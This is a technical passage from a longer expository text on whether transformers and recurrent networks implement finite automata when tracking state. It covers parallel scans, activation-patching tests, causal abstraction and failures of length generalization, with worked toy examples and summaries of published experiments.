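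Grant and colleagues also prove the limit mentioned in the discussion of the unrolled automaton, that a transformer needs at least t attention layers to carry a state through t steps. Their proof assumes that the network can compute each state only from the previous state and the current symbol, so it doesn't cover transformers that reach a later state without computing all the earlier ones. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes what swaps should show in a transformer that is deep enough to compute every state in order. The state after t symbols appears at layer t, so replacing only activations above layer t at position t should change nothing.

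### When the network writes its states down

A transformer can get around the limit on layers by writing each state in its output and then reading it back. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that do this. The written states form a chain of thought, which means the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. The paper's tasks use three groups with 60 states each, including A₅. The network reads all the input symbols, then writes the state reached after each symbol.

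To find which components affect the next written state, Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a prompt that leads to a different next state. They measured how far the probabilities of the old and new states changed. On A₅, attention heads had little effect. The important components were feedforward layers, which process each position separately: the first one, at the position of the current input symbol, and the last few, at the position of the latest written state.

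The rest of the evidence for an automaton comes mostly from observing the late feedforward layers. With 60 states and 60 possible symbols, there are 3,600 combinations, of which 60 lead to any given next state. Zhang and colleagues assigned a neuron to a state if the 60 combinations where it contributed most overlapped with the 60 that lead to that state, with a score of at least 0.2. That threshold is lenient, although random neurons would average only 0.017. They could assign 90.0% of neurons in the last layer to a state, 79.6% in the one before and 38.7% in the one before that. About 15.5% of the neurons in the last layer matched a state perfectly.

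If N and N′ are the sets of neurons active on two prompts, their two metrics are

- compression = |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|, for prompts with the same next state;
- distinction = 1 − |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|, for prompts with different next states.

If two prompts each activate 20 neurons and share 18 of them, the ratio is 18/22, or 0.82. Both metrics averaged close to 1 at every step. Vafa and colleagues use the same names for other metrics, which compare a network's outputs after different contexts.

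High values aren't very surprising here. The last feedforward layer comes just before the output, and the correct output is the name of the next state, so prompts with the same correct output should activate similar neurons. The metrics also compare prompts at the same step. Across steps, the most active neurons usually belonged to the right state (79.7%), but they made up only about a quarter of the neurons assigned to it. Zhang and colleagues infer that different steps activate partly different neurons, whereas an automaton's state is the same at every step. The metrics are consistent with the network computing the right transition, but they don't show that later steps use these neurons.

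Swapping activations and watching the later steps wouldn't settle this either, because each written state becomes an input to later steps. Suppose a network writes out the mod-4 counter's states. If a swap makes it write 0 instead of 2, every later state may follow from the written 0, even if no activation carries the state forward. The tester has to change the written state and the activations separately. In the table below, the network has just written the state, and the next input symbol is a. The second column refers to the activations at the previous position, where the network computed which state to write.

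| Written state | State in the activations | Next state if the network uses the written one | Next state if it uses the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the possibilities. For the third row, the tester swaps the activations but holds the network's written output at 2.

Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the second row by putting false states into the written text. False states earlier in the text made almost no difference, but when the latest state was false, the network wrote the correct next state only 1.7% of the time. This rules out the activations as the network's main source for the current state. It doesn't quite show that the network applied the transition to the false state, because guessing among 60 states would also be right 1.7% of the time. In a group, a network that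 applied the transition to the false state would never write the correct next state. Comparing the outputs with the state that should follow the false one would distinguish these explanations.

When Zhang and colleagues trained the network on text with such errors, it wrote the correct next state 89.6% of the time. It seemed to recover the true state from activations at the previous position. A probe had found the correct next state more than 90% of the time, but it almost always failed when they blocked access to that position in the final layer. A network can therefore learn to carry the state both in its text and in its activations.

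### Networks trained to have swappable states

Researchers can also train a network so that its states are easier to swap. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) restricts a network's activations to a learned list of vectors called codes. At each chosen place, the network replaces its activation vector with the sum of the k codes most similar to it. With k = 1, each place holds one code at a time.

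Researchers trained small transformers on walks through a machine with 100 states, each with ten equally likely successors. In the last three feedforward layers, they found codes that were active for particular states. These codes identified the states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. When the researchers replaced the codes in the feedforward layers with those for another state, the network's predictions for the next digit moved almost entirely to that state's predictions. Replacing the codes in only one layer had a much smaller effect.

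This result covers only one step, and the task makes the state unusually easy to find. The input consists of the states' own two-digit numbers, so the network can read its current state from the last two digits. Restricting the network to one code at each place also reduced its share of valid transitions from 96.8% to 63.7%. Allowing 128 codes raised the share to 95.8%, but such a network no longer has a single code to swap.

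*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes *interchange intervention training*, which uses swaps as training examples. The method chooses in advance where in the network each variable should be stored, then adjusts the network's weights so that its output after a swap matches the causal model's. If the training loss reaches zero on all pairs of inputs, the causal model is an abstraction of the network in the sense tested by the swaps. Distributed alignment search, by contrast, adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights.

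One of their examples is a network that returns "true" only if both inputs, i and j, are 1. It computes h₁ = 0.45i + 0.05j and h₂ = 0.05i + 0.5j and returns "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It is right on all four inputs but fails 6 of the 32 possible swaps, which gives an IIA of 81.25%. Copying h₁ from the input (1, 0) into the run on (0, 1), for example, gives 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, just short of the threshold. After a single training update changed the weights slightly, all 32 swaps succeeded.

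The original network already kept its two inputs largely apart, and its swaps failed by narrow margins. A low IIA in an ordinary network can have the same cause, so it helps to check how far the failed outputs were from the threshold. A high IIA after this kind of training shows that the architecture can hold such a state, but not that ordinary training would produce one. Such networks can also be used to check the test itself. If the tester trains a network to keep the counter's state in a known place and the usual search can't find it, a failed search in an ordinary network is weak evidence that the state is missing.

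## What do the tests show when a transformer computes the state in parallel?

Trained transformers with far fewer than 100 layers can output the correct state after each of 100 symbols, without writing any intermediate steps. Computing the states one after another would take about 100 layers, but a network does not have to compute them in order.

### A scan over eight symbols

Each symbol defines a map from states to states. In the mod-4 counter, a moves every state forward by one and b leaves it unchanged. We can combine the maps of neighbouring symbols without knowing which state the automaton is in. For example, "aa" moves any state forward by two. The grouping doesn't affect the result, although the order of the symbols usually does. Combining the maps for symbols 1 and 2, then those for 3 and 4, and then the two results gives the same map as adding one symbol at a time. A *parallel scan*,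 also called an associative scan, relies on this property.

A transformer can run each round of the scan in one layer. In round l, every position combines its own map with the map from 2^(l−1) positions earlier, so the maps cover up to two symbols after the first round, four after the second and eight after the third. The table shows how far each map moves the counter, modulo 4, for the string "abaababa".

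| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | a | a | b | a | b | a |
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| After layer 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last round, position 8 combines its own map for symbols 5 to 8, which moves the counter by 2, with position 4's map for symbols 1 to 4, which moves it by 3. The total is 5, which is 1 modulo 4. The counter starts in state 0, so the last row is also the sequence of its states.

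Doubling the input length adds only one round, so T symbols take about log₂ T rounds, or seven for 100 symbols. This version does more total work than a step-by-step run, using 17 combinations for eight symbols instead of eight transitions. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) describes scans whose total work grows only in proportion to the input length.

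For many automata, a map holds more information than a state. For example, the automaton that rejects every string containing "aa" has three states, S (start), A (just after an a) and X (the sink). The contexts "b" and "ab" both lead to S, so they are Myhill–Nerode equivalent. But they aren't interchangeable in the middle of a string, because from A, "b" leads to S and "ab" leads to X. This automaton has six maps but only three states, so a tester who sorts a scan's activations by state may be using the wrong categories.

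### A swap that fails in a correct network

The scan uses the same transition function as the automaton, but the variables in its causal model are products instead of states. A product is the combined map for a segment of the string, and it depends on the products for two shorter segments.

Suppose a tester wants to swap the state after four symbols. The activation at position 4 after layer 2 seems like the right one to replace, since it always holds that state. The tester copies this activation from a run that begins with "bbba", which is in state 1 after those four symbols, into the run on "abaababa", which is in state 3 at the same point.

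| State named at position | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Automaton's prediction after the swap | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Scan after the swap | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Position 8 uses the copied value, but positions 5, 6 and 7 get the beginning of the string from positions 1, 2 and 3. Scoring only the final output would therefore count a success, while scoring every step would show three failures. Swapping the state after five symbols does even worse, because position 5 doesn't hold that state until after layer 3, when no later position will use it. Yet the network outputs every state correctly when nothing is swapped.

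Swapping the products of segments does work. After layer 2, position 8 holds the product for "baba". Replacing it with the product for "bbba", which moves the counter by 1, should make the final state 3 + 1, or 0 modulo 4. Replacing it with the product for "abba" should change nothing, because "abba" and "baba" both move the counter by 2. The scan's causal model would have a high interchange intervention accuracy on these tests, although it gives the same outputs as the unrolled automaton on every ordinary input.

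### Shortcuts to automata

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) study how few layers a transformer needs to simulate an automaton. They say that a network *simulates* an automaton at length T if it gives the right state after every symbol of every string of that length. A *shortcut* is a series of such networks, one for each length, whose depth grows more slowly than T. They concentrate on shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially, since a wide enough network could memorise the answer for every string.

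"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that every finite automaton has a shortcut, meaning a transformer that simulates T steps in about log₂ T layers. The construction is a parallel scan in which each position holds a map from states to states. In layer l, one attention head reads the map at the current position, another reads the map 2^(l−1) positions back, and the feedforward layer composes the two. A map on n states is a list of n numbers, so the activations need only 2n + 2 dimensions for two maps and a position code, or ten dimensions for the mod-4 counter.

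Many automata need even fewer layers, and the counter needs only one. With eight symbols, attention can give each a weight of 1/16, so the five a's in "abaababa" add up to 5/16. The feedforward layer then in effect looks up 5/16 in a table to get state 1. Like the earlier network that recognised multiples of 4 only up to 40, this one stores the total number of a's instead of a state, and its table has to cover every total that can occur.

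Liu and colleagues use the one-layer counter as a building block in a more general construction. By the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, any automaton in a large class, called *solvable*, can be built from modular counters and memory units that keep the last value written to them. The resulting transformers have a depth that depends on the number of states but not on string length, although their width can be enormous. Automata whose maps include the 60-element group A₅ are not solvable. For these, no fixed depth is enough at reasonable width and precision unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, which researchers doubt.

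These proofs show that shortcuts exist, but not that training finds them. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 tasks with sequences of 100 symbols. For every finite automaton they tried, the best of 20 runs predicted more than 99% of states correctly on new sequences, but training was unstable. They don't claim that the networks learned the constructions in the proofs, but they found some evidence of this in a task about walking along a line with a wall at each end. Some attention heads located the nearest wall, as the corresponding proof requires.

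In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) object that the logarithmic construction needs different weights for each length and an unusual form of transformer. They prove that one set of weights can handle every length if the network repeats a block of eight layers about log₂ n times for n symbols. Without repeated layers, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, so doubling the length adds four layers. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a similar construction for networks with low numerical precision.

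Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on A₅ and recorded the longest length at which each kept at least 95% accuracy. The best results at each depth fit the formula

layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8.

By this formula, a 24-layer network can handle about 310 symbols, far more than if it computed one state per layer. Each doubling of the length required about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the proof. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven symbols. A scan would be expected to produce these results, but they concern only outputs and don't show how the networks combine the symbols.

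Training may not find a shortcut even when one exists. Zhang and colleagues, who studied transformers that write down their states, also trained some without written steps on a solvable task with 60 states. These networks failed on longer sequences, even though a constant-depth solution exists. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) calls it an open question when training favours such shortcuts over sequential or parallel composition.

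### Patching patterns for four algorithms

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, by Li, Guo and Andreas, is the most detailed attempt to identify the algorithm inside trained networks. Their networks read a sequence of rearrangements of three or five objects and output the resulting order after each rearrangement. The three-object task is based on the solvable group S₃ and has six states, while the five-object task is based on S₅, which is not solvable, and has 120.

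Li, Guo and Andreas consider four algorithms:

- The *sequential algorithm* computes one more state in each layer.
- The *parallel algorithm* finds every state within a fixed number of layers. It is available for S₃ but, as far as anyone knows, not for S₅.
- The *associative algorithm* is a parallel scan.
- The *parity-associative algorithm* first works out whether each state is an even or odd rearrangement, by counting the odd rearrangements so far. It uses a scan for the rest of the information, which they call the *parity complement*. In S₃, parity has two values and the complement three.

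They use *prefix patching* to tell these apart. The base and source inputs differ only in the first rearrangement. They run the base input and, at one layer, replace the activations at positions 1 to k with those from the source run. Only information that depends on the first rearrangement differs between the runs, so the test shows how far along the sequence that information has travelled by that layer.

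For a sequence of eight symbols, the table shows the smallest k that should make the network output the source's final state, assuming that the parallel algorithm and the parity step of the parity-associative algorithm each take one layer.

| Algorithm | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Parallel | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Associative | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
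| Parity-associative, final states of equal parity | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Parity-associative, final states of opposite parity | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The sequential algorithm moves the relevant information one position per layer. The scan moves it from position 1 to 2, then to 4 and then to 8, so the prefix has to double in length with each layer.

The last two rows show why input pairs have to be separated by parity. If the two final states have the same parity, the base run already has the right parity, and only the complement has to change. If they have opposite parity, the last position has already computed the base's parity in the first layer, and copying earlier positions can't correct it. For these pairs, copying the first four positions after layer 2 should therefore give a state with the source's complement and the base's parity, which is wrong for both inputs. Averaging over both kinds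 of pair would hide this difference and produce a region where patching seems to work half the time.

### What the trained networks learned

Li, Guo and Andreas mainly studied Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, after training it further on sequences of 100 rearrangements. On both tasks, some networks showed the associative pattern and others the parity-associative one. Changing only the order of the training data could change which pattern appeared. The researchers found no evidence of the sequential algorithm, nor of the fully parallel one on S₃.

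In the associative networks, pairs of equal parity and pairs of opposite parity both showed the same doubling pattern. In the parity-associative networks, only pairs of equal parity showed it. Pairs of opposite parity showed a pattern close to the parallel one, and patching in the middle region produced states with the wrong parity, as predicted. The networks seemed to compute parity at around layers 3 to 5.

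Other evidence supported this division. In both types of network, probes on deeper layers could decode the states of longer sequences. Probes could decode parity in early layers of the parity-associative networks, but only in the final layer, if at all, of the associative ones. The parity-associative networks also had attention heads that focused on odd rearrangements. On S₃, the strongest of these heads gave significantly more attention to odd rearrangements than to even ones at 90% of sequence lengths, compared with 3% for the strongest head in an associative network.

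Li, Guo and Andreas also set activations to zero. The later the layer, the longer the stretch they could zero just before the last position without changing the answer, because the last position already contained that information. The positions that still mattered were further apart in later layers, as a scan predicts.

They describe these patterns as necessary but not sufficient evidence for each algorithm. Their patching runs changed only the first rearrangement, so the runs show where its effect travels but not what the activations along the way represent. The runs don't test whether two different segments with the same product are interchangeable, as "baba" and "abba" should be in the counter. A network that combined its symbols in a tree but kept extra details of each segment could produce the same patterns.

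### What decides the algorithm, and where accuracy drops

A model's architecture and starting weights affected which algorithm it learned much more than its size did. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative algorithm if they started from random weights.

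Li, Guo and Andreas could also influence which algorithm a network learned. Networks first trained to predict parity learned the parity-associative algorithm, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Networks first trained to predict artificial documents with recurring topics always learned the associative algorithm, while training first on random documents had no effect. Gradually increasing the length of the sequences did not determine the algorithm, as two of five GPT-2 runs learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one.

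For these comparisons, Li, Guo and Andreas classified each network by its accuracy at different sequence lengths after 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the full patching pattern. This is reasonable because the two algorithms fail differently on long sequences. Both types of network were nearly perfect up to about the length of the training sequences, and then their accuracy fell steeply. They call the length at which accuracy falls below 98% the *cutoff length*.

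In the associative networks, the cutoff was the same for the exact state and for its parity. In the parity-associative networks, parity stayed accurate past the cutoff for the exact state. Between the two cutoffs, these networks still gave the right parity but made more mistakes about the exact state, so a two-state automaton described them better there than the full one. This is the coarsest case of the classes that Zhang and Li studied. The associative networks generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative networks. In the runs with gradually increasing lengths, only the associative networks generalised from 25 symbols to 50.

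### Tracking objects in ordinary language

Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use these algorithms for situations described in words. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". The models then had to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

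In CodeLlama-13B, a model trained largely on code, probes at the last word predicted whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy. Probes for which of all the boxes held an object were right less than 30% of the time, where chance is about 12%. If the model applied the instructions one by one, the box's earlier contents should appear in earlier layers than its final contents, but they did not. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel when the question becomes clear. Linear probes could miss a state that is encoded nonlinearly, but the models' errors are also evidence against an automaton. A "remove" instruction suppresses the object globally instead of removing it from one box. Tang and colleagues used this to predict mistakes, which they then observed.

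They suspect that their result differs from Li, Guo and Andreas's because their own instructions name the objects, which lets the model look up the relevant sentences. In the permutation tasks, no single symbol reveals where an object ends up.

### Does a scan run the automaton?

A transformer that computes the state in parallel implements the automaton by Liu and colleagues' definition of simulation, because it gives the right state at every position. There is a good case for this view. A scan combines the transitions for every possible state, including states the automaton never enters on that string, and it gets the right answer because regrouping the transition maps doesn't change their product. The definition is sufficient for someone who only needs to know which state the network will report.

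But at any fixed length, the one-layer counter and a huge lookup table meet this standard too.

On the stricter view, each state must cause the next. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* requires a causally and counterfactually faithful mapping between a system and a computation, and the scan has no such mapping to the step-by-step run. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) similarly distinguish looking up past inputs from maintaining a state through sequential updates. They acknowledge that a transformer can avoid the updates when these collapse into a simpler function of all the inputs, as the counter's updates do.

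There is also evidence that a transformer's activations don't always group together contexts that lead to the same state. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks trained to track parity came to represent equivalent contexts alike, but in a transformer this merging appeared only in the attention pattern, not in the hidden activations.

The stricter view matters for predicting or correcting errors. In a network that carries its state forward, one wrong state in the counter makes every later state wrong, and correcting it corrects them all. In the eight-symbol scan, an error at position 4 after layer 2 affects position 8 but does not affect positions 5, 6 and 7.

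One objection to the stricter view is that every fixed-depth transformer fails it on long enough strings, whatever it has learned, unless it writes its states down. We then learn more from the failure about the architecture than about the particular network. It is more informative to claim that a network computes the automaton's states by a parallel scan. This claim implies specific results for swaps, which a network that counts in one layer or handles parity separately would not produce.

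## Does an automaton that fits at training lengths still fit on longer sequences?

A causal abstraction holds for a particular set of inputs, and adding a single input can break it. Suppose a network has two inputs, i and j, each 0 or 1. The network copies i into a unit h, copies h to the output, and ignores j. A simpler model copies j into a middle variable, which corresponds to h, and copies that variable to the output. If the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the two models agree on both, and setting h to 0 or 1 changes the network's output exactly as the simpler model predicts. But if the input (1, 0) is added, the network returns 1 for it and the simpler model returns 0.

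Interventions on h couldn't reveal this mistake, because they test how h affects the output, and the mistake is in how the inputs determine h. Any abstraction could have this kind of mistake, because however well it fits a set of inputs, one can design another network that behaves identically on that set and differently on one input outside it.

### What agreement up to a fixed length leaves open

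A claim about an automaton normally covers strings of every length, but a tester can only check strings up to some length N. Infinitely many automata agree with the mod-4 counter on those strings. For any M of at least N, one such automaton matches the counter on strings of up to M symbols and rejects all longer ones. A lookup table is also a finite automaton, with a separate state for each string of up to N symbols and a sink state for all longer ones. If N is 12, the table has 8,192 states.

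A known limit on the number of states would make a finite test sufficient. Two automata with m and n states can be treated as one automaton with m + n states, so by the earlier bound on suffixes, if any string separates their start states, one of length at most m + n − 2 does. If a tester knew that a network behaved like an automaton with at most eight states, agreement with the counter on all 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols would therefore be enough. In practice, nobody has such a guarantee for a trained network. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) includes a theorem that a network can fit short inputs and fail on longer ones if it reads a position or a recurrent state that drifts with length. In its experiments, a transformer that reversed strings of 40 symbols without error was at chance by length 50.

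Some networks remain correct on sequences far longer than those they were trained on. *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration* (2026) trains ten copies of a recurrent network, each from a different random start, to add 5 to 20 digits modulo 10, which takes a ten-state automaton. Six made no errors even at 100,000 times the training length. One of the others dropped to a steady 67.6% accuracy at about 2,700 digits, so a test at 100 times the training length might have missed the problem. The networks that failed each applied a consistent wrong rule, so a different automaton might describe each of them well.

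### Four ways for a fit to break

The length at which accuracy falls, such as the cutoff lengths of the networks that used a scan, doesn't show what went wrong. Zhang and Li observed that a network can keep a coarser class after losing the exact state, but this doesn't show what went wrong either.

Suppose the toy network turns its pair (x, y) by 91° instead of 90° on each a, and accepts when x is greater than ½. It classifies every string with at most 30 a's correctly. After 31 a's, the counter is in state 3, so the network should reject. But its stored state has drifted by 31°, which makes x 0.52, and the network accepts.

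A short-to-long transplant can identify this fault. After 40 a's, the pair is at 40° and the network correctly accepts. It should reject after three more a's, but it accepts again. If the tester first replaces the pair with (1, 0), taken from a short run in state 0, the network rejects after the same three a's.

Now suppose the pair makes exact quarter turns, but another unit counts the symbols and blocks all further turns once the count reaches 40. After 40 a's, the pair is exactly (1, 0), so the transplant changes nothing and the network still wrongly accepts after three more a's. The network has kept the correct state but can no longer update it. The tester can confirm this by copying the pair from the long run into a short one, where it continues to turn correctly.

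In a recurrent network, the tester must transplant only part of the state vector, because transplanting all of it would just reproduce an ordinary short run.

| What goes wrong | Swap | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The stored state drifts | Copy the state from a short run into the long run | The long run continues correctly |
| The transition fails on an intact state | Copy the state from the long run into a short run | The short run continues correctly, although the long run doesn't |
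| Position codes leave their trained range | Give a short string the position codes of late positions | The short string fails too |
| The network used a shortcut all along | Swap states between two short runs | The output doesn't follow the source state, even at training lengths |

A network can have several of these faults at once. In a transformer, position codes outside their trained range can also make a transition fail even when the state is intact, so a tester who finds a transition failure should check the position codes next.

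### Drift that a network can't correct

Whether a drifting state recovers depends on how the network updates it. An *affine* update multiplies the state vector by a matrix and adds another vector. The matrix and the added vector may depend on the input symbol but not on the state. Many recent recurrent networks, including Mamba, use affine updates because they allow fast parallel training. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) proves that such a network can't both preserve its states exactly and correct errors that move one state toward another.

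The proof uses a sequence that returns every state to itself, as "aaaa" does in the counter. Let the combined effect of the sequence be F(h) = Ah + b, and let c and c′ be the vectors for two states. If the network preserves both, then F(c) = c and F(c′) = c′. Subtracting gives

A(c − c′) = c − c′.

So A leaves every difference between two state vectors unchanged, and every linear combination of such differences. If an error e of this kind moves the network from c to c + e, then F(c + e) = c + e, so the error remains. When each step adds a small error in the same direction, as in the 91° example, the errors accumulate. A nonlinear update can avoid this, for instance by moving the pair to the nearest of its four proper values after each turn.

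Chung and colleagues trained 13 recurrent architectures on sequences of up to 60 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 1,000. The two with nonlinear, state-dependent updates remained at least 90% accurate up to 1,000 symbols on all three tasks. On counting modulo 6, none of the 11 affine architectures maintained that accuracy beyond 400 symbols. These are the best results from a search over settings and random seeds, so they don't show how reliably training produces networks that perform this well.

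The same experiments offer a way to predict failure. Let R be the average distance between a state vector and the mean vector for its automaton state, and let M be the smallest distance between two of those means, both measured in the space from which the network computes its output. When R/M is below ½, a vector at the average distance is closer to its own mean than to any other. On a task with six states, the step at which R/M first reached ½ predicted the length at which affine networks failed well, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales. Accuracy dropped later than that step, when R/M was close to 1.

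Growing activations don't necessarily make a network worse on long sequences. One of the affine networks amplified any noise that Chung and colleagues added, but it was still among the best because the distances between its states grew too.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), studying language models in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, similarly propose that networks fail on long sequences because they reach states that did not occur in training. In a version of Mamba trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the spread of values in the state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at 2,048. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu therefore trained existing models a little further with *state passing*, in which most sequences start from the final state of a different sequence instead of from zero.

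A hundred more training steps with state passing, about 0.02% of the original training, were enough for three sizes of the model to keep predicting well up to 32,000 tokens. Starting from random states with a matching mean and variance didn't work for the largest model, which needed realistic states. After state passing, the states were larger at nearly all positions, but the models could now use them.

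State passing uses a whole-vector swap for training. To apply it to the counter, a trainer could run the network on a string x, starting from its state after a string w, and label x with the counter's answer on wx. This would expose the network to states from long strings without running it through each long string in full. The theorem by Chung and colleagues would still apply to an affine network, so state passing might delay its failure but couldn't teach it to correct errors between states.

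### Transplants in looped transformers

Looped transformers repeat the same layers, so they can make more passes on a longer input. Liang and colleagues used short-to-long transplants to find out why such networks still fail. In their main task, the input names a starting entity and a list of relations, which the network must follow one by one. The entities act as states and the relations as symbols. Each training example had at most 11 relations and gave only the final answer.

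In one of the two designs, the number of passes grows with the input. A marker at the end of the input holds the current entity, and each pass applies the next relation. Final answers were right 100% of the time with 11 relations, 70.3% with 19 and 1.6% with 29.

The transition itself still worked beyond the training range. Liang and colleagues copied the marker's vector from one run into another at the same pass. If the transition works, the network should then apply the base run's next relation to the source run's entity. On inputs with 19 relations, it did so 93.8% of the time at relation 11 and 95.2% at relation 14.

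For the transplant, they made 64 pairs of inputs with the same starting entity and the same first 19 relations, so both runs should go through the same first 19 entities after the start. The longer input in each pair had ten more relations at the end. From relation 12 to relation 19, the long runs produced the right next entity only 5.5% of the time. Replacing the marker's vector with the one from the short run at the same pass raised this to 83.6%, almost the same as the short runs' 84.0%.

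This is good evidence that the damage was in the marker's vector. The damage came from the ten extra relations rather than from extra updates, since the two runs had made the same number of passes at the time of the swap. Only the marker had access to those relations, because it comes after them. The swap copied the whole vector, so it doesn't show which part was damaged.

Another fault lay outside the marker. The vector for each relation carries a signal of whether the network has already used that relation, and this signal weakened by about two-thirds between relations 11 and 23. When Liang and colleagues gave relation 14 the vector it normally has two passes after its use, the network applied the relation correctly only 9.4% of the time. Adding the missing signal, which they had estimated from relations 5 to 11, raised this to 93.8%.

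The network hardly ever recovered from a mistake. On a separate set of 64 inputs with 19 relations, 21 runs went wrong at an intermediate step, and none of them returned to the right sequence of entities and stayed there. With 29 relations, all 64 went wrong and none recovered.

An automaton in the wrong state would continue from that state, so its next entity would be the one that should follow the mistaken entity. This happened in only 2 of the 64 longer runs and none of the 21 shorter ones. At the first error in the longer runs, the network gave its top choice an average probability of only about 0.035. The marker apparently no longer held a definite state.

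In the second design, each entity appears at the position of the relation that leads to it, and drift is harder to separate from transition failure. Five passes after an entity first became readable, the network's output stage could still decode it from the same position 96.9% of the time. But when Liang and colleagues copied this older vector to a place where the network needed it for the next step, the probability of the correct next entity peaked at 0.038, compared with 0.650 for a fresh vector. Adding a fixed direction to the older vector raised the peak to 0.698. A probe would therefore have shown an intact state even though the transition could no longer use it.

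An answer can get worse even when the input stays the same length. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave looped transformers the transition table of a small automaton and 32 symbols to run through it. The networks computed one new state per pass. After pass 8, they copied the vector at position 8 from one run to another. In each of ten networks, all 24 later states and outputs matched the automaton's prediction in all 237 pairs of runs where the copy should have made a difference.

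Networks trained in the same way predicted the final state and output correctly every time after 32 passes, but their accuracy fell to 60.8% after one more pass and 22.3% after 64. A perfect swap result at the trained number of passes therefore doesn't carry over to a longer run, even on the same input. Training on the state after a randomly chosen symbol, instead of always the last, kept accuracy at 99.8% after 64 passes.

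Even then, a position could produce the correct answer before its vector was usable as a state. When Zhou and colleagues froze each position's vector as soon as its answer appeared, final accuracy fell from 100% to 4.1%. Freezing it four passes later did not reduce accuracy.

### Position codes and shortcuts

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared looped transformers with and without position codes. In the task, five people each hold a coloured ball, pairs exchange balls, and the network has to say who holds which ball at the end. The training sequences had 2 to 10 exchanges. The table shows how often the networks got all five balls right.

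| Network | 2–10 exchanges | 11–19 | 20–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repeated layer, no position codes | 100% | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| One repeated layer, a separate code for each position | 100% | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| Seven different layers, no position codes | 100% | 28.1% | 0.0% |

A larger looped network reached 35.1% on 20 to 40 exchanges, but even the best networks were near chance on 40 to 80. Adding position codes clearly hurt, but these results cover only outputs, so they don't show why. The codes might disrupt a transition that otherwise works, or they might encourage the network to learn a separate rule for each position. To check for disruption, a tester could copy a state from a late position in a long run into a short run with familiar codes. If the network continues correctly from that state in the short run but not in the long one, the state was intact. To check for separate rules,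 the tester could swap states between different positions within the training range.

Good results on long sequences can also come from a shortcut. Another task in *Beyond the Training Horizon* starts with a number s and repeatedly replaces it with sx + 1 modulo M, where x is the next symbol. Suppose M is 50 and the last two symbols are 10 and 5. The 10 changes s to 10s + 1, and the 5 changes that to 50s + 6, which is 6 modulo 50 whatever s was. A network can therefore answer correctly without tracking the earlier states, and longer sequences are no harder. If M is prime and x is never a multiple of M, each step keeps different states distinct, so this shortcut isn't available.

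The design with the marker handled longer sequences for every composite M that Liang and colleagues tried, but for only one prime, 11. The early states were hard to decode from the network with M = 50 and much easier with M = 11. A tester should therefore check how much the correct answer depends on early symbols before treating accuracy on long sequences as evidence that the network stores a state.

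### Withholding pairs of symbols

A network might also handle longer strings by relying on short patterns of symbols that appeared in training. *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (Lee, 2026) leaves some short patterns out of the training strings. The task is to track the order of two separate sets of three objects, which takes 36 states. The symbols a₀ and a₁ rearrange the first set, and a₂ and a₃ rearrange the second. No training string has a₀ next to a₂, but every test string contains both a₀a₂ and a₂a₀.

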